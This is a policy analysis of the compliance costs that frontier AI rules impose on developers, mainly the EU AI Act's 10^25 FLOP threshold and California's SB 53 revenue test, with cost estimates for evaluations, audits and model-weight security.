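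A company learns less from a cheaper review. In the minimalist version, a Big Four accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts. In the comprehensive version, accountants and technical specialists return every year, examine the company's systems and check its safety framework item by item. Accounting firms have little experience of frontier AI, and specialist evaluators have little experience of auditing. Hiring both provides the full range of skills but requires extra contracts.

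*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest for frontier developers in general, including those up to a year behind the best models, and the next level for the companies closest to the front. Near-frontier developers would still be audited, but less heavily. Much of the work would be repeated, because a major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated monitoring would continue in between. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, observes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so tests also go out of date quickly.

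Computing is another expense. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR used $400,000 of model credits, paid for by OpenAI, to investigate a single security incident. That is nearly as much as The Future Society allowed for the entire outside evaluation of a 10^26 model, a figure that excluded computing. This suggests that the 2023 figures are too low for AI agents, which can use a great deal of computing on one long task. However, an investigation is not a routine test, and the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their retail price.

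The largest developers have already accepted some of this expense. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A later legal requirement would therefore add little to their costs. The agreement also brings six rich customers at once into an auditing market that is not yet mature.

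### Protecting the weights

Security engineers grade AI developers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 1 can stop amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, and level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on level 5, informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 or getting to level 3, and that a few seemed well below that.

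At the lower security levels, the law may add little cost for an established laboratory. RAND observes, in a report on protecting the research ideas behind AI models, that lower-level measures closely match good practice that most frontier developers may already follow. The EU asks for "adequate" protection, and California makes large developers describe how they secure unreleased weights. A startup whose researchers keep weights on their laptops would need to spend more. Thiergart said this still happened in some laboratories. There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of moving from level 2 to level 3.

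The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes Level 5 protections against attackers equivalent to a thousand experts with up to $1 billion to spend. It puts the model weights on a network with no outside connections, in buildings that follow government rules for handling secrets. Anyone with unescorted access needs the deepest level of vetting, and no one may work there alone. The first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and changes to chip design, because developers could not add them in a hurry.

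The only dollar figure for level 5 comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which estimates that full-scale level 5 data centres would take "tens of billions in funding" and proposes that the government own them. The sum covers whole data centres, much of which developers would build anyway, so the extra cost of security is smaller by an unknown amount. Neither California nor the EU requires level 5.

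The largest compliance cost therefore depends on the level of security. At level 5, it is probably security, because even if security made up only 1% of the cost of a $10 billion data centre, it would cost $100 million, far more than any of the estimates for testing or paperwork. At the level current laws seem to expect, testing could easily cost an established laboratory more than security.

The case that security is the least divisible cost is stronger. A developer can test for biological risks this year and add another field next year, and each test is useful on its own. Security is harder to add in stages because an attacker will use any weakness that remains. But some security costs do vary with the number of staff and sites, and chip makers can spread the cost of built-in protections over every chip they sell. Thiergart and colleagues warn, however, that developers must approach chip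 makers years ahead to influence a design, and a small customer is unlikely to have much influence.

Strict security can also reduce a developer's sales and slow its research. Thiergart thinks that dividing staff into sealed compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would slow research too much for the AI industry. The talk also left open whether a laboratory at level 5 could serve customers. A large company that uses its best models mainly for its own research might accept not serving them, but a startup that lives on sales of its only model could not.

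### Fixed per company, fixed per model or growing with use

The estimates above suggest the following division, although no published accounts confirm it.

| Duty | Fixed per company | Fixed per model | Grows with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Nearly all | Small updates | None |
| Model report | Little | Nearly all | None |
| Internal tests for dangerous abilities | Core team and tools | Most | Little |
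| Outside evaluation | Contracts and legal work | Fees, staff time and computing | Little |
| Company-wide audit | Most | Reviews after major releases | Little |
| Incident reporting | Someone on call | Little | Number of cases |
| Weight security | Most, plus an amount per employee and site | Little | Extra sites that serve customers |
| Screening requests for misuse | Building the system | Adapting it to each model | Most |

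When a cost is fixed per model, near-frontier developers that release fewer models pay less in total, but this difference is small compared with the gap in revenue.

Suppose a developer releases two models of 10^26 FLOP a year. It pays The Future Society's prices for testing, pays for as much computing for each outside evaluation as METR's investigation used, and needs the highest of the chatbots' estimates for paperwork. The remaining $1.6 million in the budget is an assumption. It would pay for three or four security specialists at the memo's top salary but would fall far short of the cost of level 5.

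| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Internal evaluations, two models | $1.4 million |
| Outside evaluations, two models | $0.9 million |
| Computing for outside evaluations | $0.8 million |
| Documents and reports | $0.3 million |
| Security beyond existing practice (assumed) | $1.6 million |
| **Total** | **$5.0 million** |

**Illustrative only: the same $5 million at four levels of revenue**

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
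|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% |
| $200 million | 2.5% |
| $2 billion | 0.25% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% |

More releases would barely raise the largest company's compliance costs as a share of revenue. Each extra model adds about $1.5 million, so a company that releases six a year would pay about $11 million, which is still less than 0.06% of $20 billion. A higher security standard would have a much larger effect. If it raised the total to $50 million, a company with $200 million in revenue would pay 25% of its revenue, and one with $20 million would pay 2.5 times its revenue.

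For a company funded by investors, it is better to compare compliance costs with spending than with revenue. If the smallest developer in the table spends $500 million a year on chips and research, compliance adds 1% to its budget. A compliance cost of 25% of revenue is a much more serious threat to a developer that must cover its costs from sales.

### Ways of lowering the cost

Developers could share evaluators and tests. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is expensive to design but much cheaper to run again on another company's model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make their procedures reproducible and automate them where possible, and suggest that small specialist firms form consortia. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* proposes a single body that would develop frontier standards and could oversee yearly audits by established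 audit firms. With common standards, a startup wouldn't have to negotiate its own, but the standards could suit large companies better if those companies do most of the drafting.

The supply of evaluators matters as much as the rules. Stan reported that California lawmakers passed SB 813 in 2026 to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification would help small developers tell good evaluators from bad ones, but it would leave them fewer to choose from if few firms qualify.

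Public testing bodies could do some of the work for free. IFP proposes government test sites for attacks on AI hardware, and quarterly exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into important AI systems with techniques that commercial testers cannot match. Developers would still have to pay for their own staff's time, which The Future Society estimates at about €34,000 of the roughly €92,000 cost of a one-month outside evaluation.

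Brundage and colleagues call for changing how auditors are paid, mainly to make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A levy could also help small developers by spreading the fees more evenly. Suppose each of the four companies in the revenue table needs a $1 million audit. If they paid the combined $4 million through a levy on revenue, the rate would be 0.018%. The smallest company would pay $3,600 and the largest $3.6 million. In the terms used earlier, the levy lowers F and raises v. The largest company would have good reason to object, because it would be paying for its competitors' audits.

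Templates and good preparation save smaller amounts. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a common way to show that they comply, and California accepts system cards, so developers don't have to write a second report. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with reviewers, bringing in lawyers early, and fixing obvious problems in an internal review before the external one begins.

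Safety work that developers already do voluntarily reduces the added cost of compliance, mainly for established companies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, for example, it wrote that it already documented its attempts to make its models misbehave and explained its release decisions. Newcomers also benefit somewhat. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, and a startup can read these before writing its own, but it still needs its own secure buildings and trained staff.

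## The European Union's 10^25 presumption

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test for its strictest duties on AI models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, whether the model comes from Google or from a company with no customers. In the earlier example of three incumbents and a weaker rival, this corresponds to the rule that covers all four developers. A near-frontier developer has two possible ways to get relief: it can contest its model's classification, or the European Commission can change the threshold.

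### From the training plan to the extra duties

The Act's broadest duties apply to every "general-purpose" model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

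Article 51 defines the stricter class, systemic-risk models, as those with "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The current text, on the Commission's *Article 51* page, contains no condition about the provider's revenue, staff or funding.

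According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Providers usually know they will cross the threshold before they do. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, cites the Act's explanation that developers reserve computing capacity well in advance. A laboratory that approves a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission within two weeks of approval, perhaps months before the model is finished.

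When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example because it is far less capable than the best models. The extra duties apply from the time the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, they end when it informs the provider. A provider that delays compliance while it waits for an answer therefore risks breaching them.

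This route should become more promising for near-frontier developers, because a model just above 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the best models every year. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and comparing its model with the best ones takes some of the same testing it hopes to avoid. The argument also concerns one model's "specific characteristics", so the provider will probably need a new argument for its next model. The Act allows rebuttal only "exceptionally", which suggests that lawmakers did not intend it as a routine option for smaller companies.

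A provider that does not get an exception must evaluate its model, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the evaluations must use state-of-the-art methods and include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

Until the EU publishes a formal standard, providers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. Those that reject the Code have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate, which is easier for a company with a large legal department.

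Crossing the threshold also removes an exemption for open-source models. Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence normally don't have to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies building on the model, or appoint an EU representative. The European Commission's *Article 53* page confirms that the documentation exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. A startup that gives away its weights therefore faces documentation requirements at 10^25 as well as testing and security requirements.

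| Model | Documentation and copyright duties | Systemic-risk duties | Open-source relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, up to 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Only if the Commission designates the model or it has high-impact capabilities | Yes |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes, unless the provider wins an exception | No |

### Designation below the threshold

A developer that stays below 10^25 may still face the extra duties, because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

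Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out the list in Annex XIII of the Act, which begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation. A March 2025 explanation by the European Commission adds evaluations of capabilities, the number of users, how far the model can scale and its access to tools. Annex XIII also presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is the closest the rules come to a test of commercial size. It can bring a widely used model into the systemic-risk category, but a small customer base doesn't exempt a model above 10^25 FLOP.

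The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation at the earliest, and must give new, detailed reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to protection for trade secrets.

Under the Act, the Commission can still cover efficient developers that stay below the threshold by designating their models. But it has to examine each model, while the compute threshold applies automatically, so designation may cover few of these developers.

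### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most AI companies adapt existing models. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the company has to document only the changes and the new training data.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A third of that, about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, would cost roughly $14 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Ordinary fine-tuning costs far less. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, drafted the rule in April 2025. At the time, it knew of no modification large enough to make a company the provider of a systemic-risk model, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*.

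Many developers keep their training compute secret, so a company adapting a model may be unable to calculate the normal threshold, which is a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains that the company should then use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The first figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or less than $4 million of computing. If the original model had used as much compute as Llama 3, the normal threshold would be almost four times higher.

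The one-third rule also favours small firms that build on a larger developer's model over those that train a competing one. A startup that trains its own model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes on all the systemic-risk duties. A startup that modifies Llama 3 with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP does not become a provider, although it has used more computing and probably has a more capable model. Meta remains responsible for the original model.

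### Relief for small and mid-sized firms

The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either at most €50 million in turnover or at most €43 million in assets. A newer category, the small mid-cap, extends to companies with fewer than 750 staff and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in assets. A near-frontier developer could qualify on turnover even if it held a billion euros of investors' money.

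But the Act's help for such companies mostly concerns high-risk applications. For example, small firms can use simplified technical documents for those. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amending law, began as a proposal to delay parts of the Act and extend the same simplified treatment to small mid-caps (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*). The Omnibus did not create a size exemption for developers of systemic-risk models. The Commission's edition of the Act marks every passage the Omnibus changed, and Articles 51, 52 and 53 have no marks.

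The Code of Practice gives these developers some relief. Article 56 of the Act requires reporting commitments in such codes to reflect differences in size and capacity. The Code's safety and security chapter therefore allows simplified compliance for small firms and small mid-caps, such as exemptions from some reporting commitments. That could save some staff time, but the company still has to test its model, reduce the risks and protect the weights, and this work makes up most of the cost. By the Future Society's 2023 estimates, even removing all documentation and quality-management work would save only €360,000 of the roughly €1 million compliance cost for a model of 10^25 FLOP.

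Fines can also be harsher for small model developers. For breaches of the rules on AI applications, the Act caps a small firm's fine at a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower. For model providers, Article 101 as adopted in 2024 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with less than €500 million in turnover. A developer with €100 million in yearly turnover could in theory be fined 15% of it, while one with €20 billion could be fined at most 3%. The Commission may well fine a small company far less than the maximum, but the risk gives the company another reason to spend on lawyers.

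### How many models and developers the number covers

Lawmakers chose 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still described their developers as "a handful of companies", but added that this might change. Falling computing costs can quickly enlarge that group. If chip performance grew 1.65-fold each year and the rental price stayed at $2 an hour, a 10^25 FLOP training run that costs $11 million today would cost about $2.5 million in three years. Many startups could afford that, though their models would probably be far from the frontier by then.

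Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the number of models will grow. They expected the total computing used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4-fold growth and the 6.3-fold growth seen in past training runs, with the forecast given three times as much weight. They assumed that 40% of the computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

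Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the 2023 data, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total, and they assumed that this pattern would continue. They varied the largest model's share, mostly between 5% and 50%, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. A smaller share leaves room for more models of similar size.

**Forecast number of models above each threshold at the end of the year: median, with 90% range in brackets**

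| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 therefore applies to the EU's threshold, and California's 10^26 threshold would cover about half as many. These totals include models the EU might not regulate. Some will be available only in China, and some make only images or video, which may not count as general-purpose. The totals also leave out some models, because the underlying database includes only those that are notable in some way, such as for their cost or performance.

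Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within the predicted ranges. This check provides limited support because they had used data from those years to build the model. Later evidence suggests that the forecast for 10^26 was too high. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates, which CSIS cites, put only three models above that threshold. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch had projected around 30 notable ones by the start of 2027, and about 10 in its conservative scenario. Some large training runs may be secret, but Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models suggests that developers have also been getting more out of smaller runs.

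Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above the EU's threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out. This is in line with the forecast. CSIS's figures from the following year total only about 18 models above 10^25, so the two counts probably use different inclusion standards.

Compliance costs fall on companies, and the 33 models come from only 12 of them. OpenAI has eight models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu have two each, while Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each. The top three companies account for 19 of the models, so they can spread their company-wide compliance costs over more models than Mistral can.

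Neither forecast includes the number of developers. If the ratio stayed at 2.75 models per developer, 165 models at the end of 2028 would mean 60 developers. The real figure will probably be lower, because existing developers keep releasing models. Even 30 would be far more than a handful, and most of the newcomers would be smaller than Google or OpenAI.

### Mistral and Zhipu

Mistral, based in Paris, is the clearest European example of a near-frontier developer above the threshold. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 used 2.1 × 10^25. Both estimates are uncertain. Epoch based the second partly on a method that infers compute from test scores, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put Mistral Large 2 just under the threshold.

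| Model | Epoch's estimate | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $12 million |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $24 million |
| Zhipu GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | $13 million |
| Zhipu GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million |

In the earlier illustration, compliance cost $5 million a year for a developer with two models of 10^26 FLOP. That figure is probably high for Mistral under current security expectations, because smaller models are cheaper to test. It would be 5% of revenue for a company that earns $100 million a year and 0.5% for one that earns $1 billion. A successful AI startup can grow fast enough that a heavy burden becomes light within two years, as long as investors cover the shortfall until then.

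Epoch's estimates put both Mistral models well below California's 10^26 threshold. Mistral therefore has the full set of systemic-risk duties in its home market for models that California's frontier law would not cover. More of the compliance cost is new for Mistral than for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need safety documents for California anyway.

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including both of Mistral's, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but new models above the threshold get no such delay.

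Zhipu's GLM-4 was only 20% over the threshold. A training run about a sixth smaller would have stayed under it, perhaps with little loss in quality. A sharp threshold therefore gives a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP an incentive to stop early, saving a little on computing and a lot on compliance. However, the Commission allows a 30% margin in compute estimates, so a good-faith estimate for GLM-4 might fall on either side of the threshold.

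Zhipu can also stay out of the EU, which Mistral cannot. That decision depends on how much revenue it earns there. Suppose a Chinese developer has $100 million in worldwide revenue, of which $4 million comes from Europe. The company could bear a compliance cost of $5 million a year, but that exceeds its European revenue, so it would do better to leave. The earlier objection that investors will fund losses for years is weaker here, because leaving one region is much easier than closing the company. If enough foreign developers leave, Mistral and the other companies that stay in Europe face less competition.

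The Commission regards making a model available for download in the EU as putting it on the market there, so a developer that publishes its weights worldwide cannot avoid the Act simply by having no European customers.

### Whether to move the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, so support for change is not limited to governments with AI companies to protect.

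Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match California's and exempt Mistral and Zhipu, but it would also exempt nearly everyone else. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would also be exempt. A higher threshold therefore could not spare near-frontier developers without also exempting models from several of their largest competitors.

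The case for a lower threshold became prominent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable model in January 2025. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons that many models had probably passed the threshold, but that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach the frontier with less computing. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) also listed reinforcement learning among the techniques that weaken the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more efficient models, but it would also bring in many small developers whose models are not dangerous. Regnier wanted the Commission to supplement the threshold with capability benchmarks.

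Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run, set at one-tenth of its compute. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. The largest run on Epoch's list is Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates are above that, and their developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) can all afford to comply.

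A threshold set relative to the largest training run would suit smaller developers much better than a fixed number. But the largest run may be secret, so a company might not know in advance whether the law covers it. A single enormous run could also free every other developer from the duties, even though their models would be no less dangerous. And a relative threshold would still miss models that are capable for their size.

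Keeping the 10^25 threshold at least gives developers a number they can plan around. In principle, the Act already allows for errors in both directions, since providers of harmless models can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate dangerous models below the threshold. How well this works depends on how much a rebuttal costs and how many models the Commission can examine. Meyers and colleagues, whose project had support from Amazon, Microsoft and others, recommend that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute thresholds altogether.

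The Commission has been slow to decide whether to update the compute threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

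### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission said that its AI Office would continue to rely first on technical discussions with providers, and would use the new powers where those were not enough. It also said that most relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American opposition to international regulation. By then, critics in Europe were complaining about the pace of enforcement and the lack of resources for it.

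The AI Office's evaluation unit began this work with 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, there will be about two models above the threshold for each member of staff at the end of 2026. By the end of 2028 there would be between four and five, unless the unit grows or the threshold changes.

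A small unit will probably concentrate on the largest developers and could have only occasional discussions with near-frontier ones. But near-frontier developers cannot count on light oversight when they plan a model, and a business customer may want proof of compliance even if the Commission never asks for it. Understaffing could also raise their costs, because a developer that contests its classification has to keep up the extra duties until the Commission answers. The longer the answer takes, the more the developer spends on compliance for a model that may turn out to be exempt.

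## California's revenue test

Under EU law, a near-frontier developer above the compute threshold has the same duties as Google. In California, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP takes on the full duties only if its revenue also exceeds $500 million, and otherwise has lighter ones. In the earlier example of three incumbents and a weaker rival, California's rule corresponds to the case where the rival pays a smaller compliance cost and stays in the market.

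### From training cost to company revenue

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, had no revenue test. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million, so the two thresholds nearly coincided at first. At the rate of chip progress assumed earlier, the same run would cost about $25 million after three years, and SB 1047 would no longer have covered it. The cost threshold would therefore have exempted later entrants automatically, however capable their models were.

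Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The working group he then convened was also wary of exempting developers by size. Its June 2025 report, by Bommasani and colleagues, cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics, because a small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek did, and because such thresholds can also catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

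In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The amended bill applied to every developer above the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". In September, further amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

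The September amendments also created a second tier. Developers below the revenue threshold have a few duties under the final law, whereas the July version would have given them none.

| Yearly revenue of a developer above 10^26 FLOP | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | None | Lighter duties |
| $100 million to $500 million | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| Over $500 million | Full duties | Full duties |

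Raising the threshold therefore helped mid-sized developers, while the smallest ones ended up with more to do than under the July version.

Most of the other September cuts helped the largest developers. The July version would have required yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law requires none. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a first-offence penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or about $11 million for a $112 million training run. Developers also now send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, rather than having to publish the assessments.

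Lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's power to change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's Department of Technology now recommends changes, which only the legislature can adopt. The July version had already barred the Attorney General from extending the definition to less well-resourced developers, or to those well behind the frontier, without a new law.

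### Two sets of duties

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), divides the duties as follows.

| Subject | Every developer above 10^26 FLOP | Only large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Report with each new model | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement |
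| Internal use of models | None | Send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework |
| Redactions | Explain them and keep the originals for five years | Nothing further |
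| Safety employees | Do not silence or punish those who report dangers; tell them their rights | Run an anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Civil penalties under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The duties in the middle column should cost little. The report on a new model could fit on a page, and incident reports should be rare because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or a wider catastrophe, so a startup may have nothing to report when a foreign intelligence service steals its best model.

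A smaller developer that fails to report an incident also breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. This may explain why some summaries, such as *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers only.

Employee protections have more force against small developers because employees can sue. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the legislature's final vote, warns that the protections could become a "layoff shield". A court must grant temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the rules, and an appeal does not suspend that relief. Such a lawsuit could distract a startup more than the paperwork. But the protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and a developer can still dismiss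 them for unrelated conduct.

### Whose revenue counts

The $500 million threshold applies to gross revenue from all sources, including sales unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain with $2 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP.

A developer's revenue also includes that of its affiliates, meaning any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same owner. This prevents a developer from escaping the test by moving its sales into a sister company. xAI, for example, had little revenue of its own when it trained Grok 3, but it would have counted as large had SB 53 been in force, because Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, whose revenue was well above $500 million a year. A minority investor is normally not an affiliate, so a startup does not become large just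 because Nvidia owns a tenth of it. However, the law does not define control, so whether an investor with unusual voting rights is an affiliate could be disputed.

The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company can go a long time before the full duties apply. Suppose a developer earns $5 million in January 2027 and its revenue grows by 25% a month. In December it earns $58 million, a pace of about $700 million a year. But its total for 2027 is only $271 million, so it keeps the lighter duties throughout 2028. Similarly, a developer whose sales collapse keeps the full duties until the following January.

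### The size of the cliff

When a developer crosses the revenue threshold, it has to earn enough extra profit to pay for the extra duties before growth leaves it better off. The revenue it needs is

extra revenue = yearly cost of crossing ÷ profit margin

A developer that earns a 20% margin before compliance costs makes a $100 million profit at exactly $500 million in revenue. If crossing the threshold costs $5 million a year, its profit falls to about $95 million just above that point. It then needs $25 million more in revenue ($5 million ÷ 0.20), or $525 million in total, to bring its profit back to $100 million.

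A developer that doubles its revenue every year grows from $500 million to $525 million in about 26 days. At 10% annual growth, it takes about six months, and at 3%, about 20 months. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, the cost is an even smaller share of a fast-growing company's revenue. If the company earns $501 million one year and twice as much the next, the $5 million falls due in the second year, when it is 0.5% of revenue.

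The $5 million estimate is also probably too high for California, because most of it was for evaluations and security, and the state sets no standard for either. If the developer already does this work, crossing the revenue threshold adds little more than the cost of the documents, which was about $0.3 million in the earlier illustration. At a 20% margin, $1.5 million in extra revenue would cover that cost.

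**Extra revenue needed to cover the cost of crossing**

| Yearly cost of crossing | 5% margin | 20% margin | 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 million | $6 million | $1.5 million | $0.6 million |
| $5 million | $100 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| $50 million | $1 billion | $250 million | $100 million |

The cliff becomes serious when the duties are expensive and the margin is thin. Mandatory outside audits, a high security standard, or separate requirements from several states that use the same $500 million line would all raise the cost. If compliance cost $50 million and the margin were 5%, a developer that reached the line would have to triple its revenue to $1.5 billion before it earned more than it had just below the line.

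A developer that loses money on each sale has no margin to cover the cost, but it may still have a strong reason to grow. If investors value it at ten times its revenue, holding back $25 million in sales would save $5 million a year but would reduce the company's value by $250 million.

The test is most likely to distort the timing of sales. A developer on track for $503 million in annual revenue could delay $4 million of sales from December to January and avoid the full duties for a year. The delayed sales would count towards the next year's total, so a growing company could not do this for long.

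Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions concerns that developers might reorganise to stay under the revenue threshold or train models just under 10^26 FLOP. The affiliate rule makes reorganising difficult. Training just under the compute threshold is more plausible, because a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP carries no duties under SB 53, whoever trained it. But the law also counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by stopping the original run early and adding the rest afterwards.

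### Laboratories with capital and few sales

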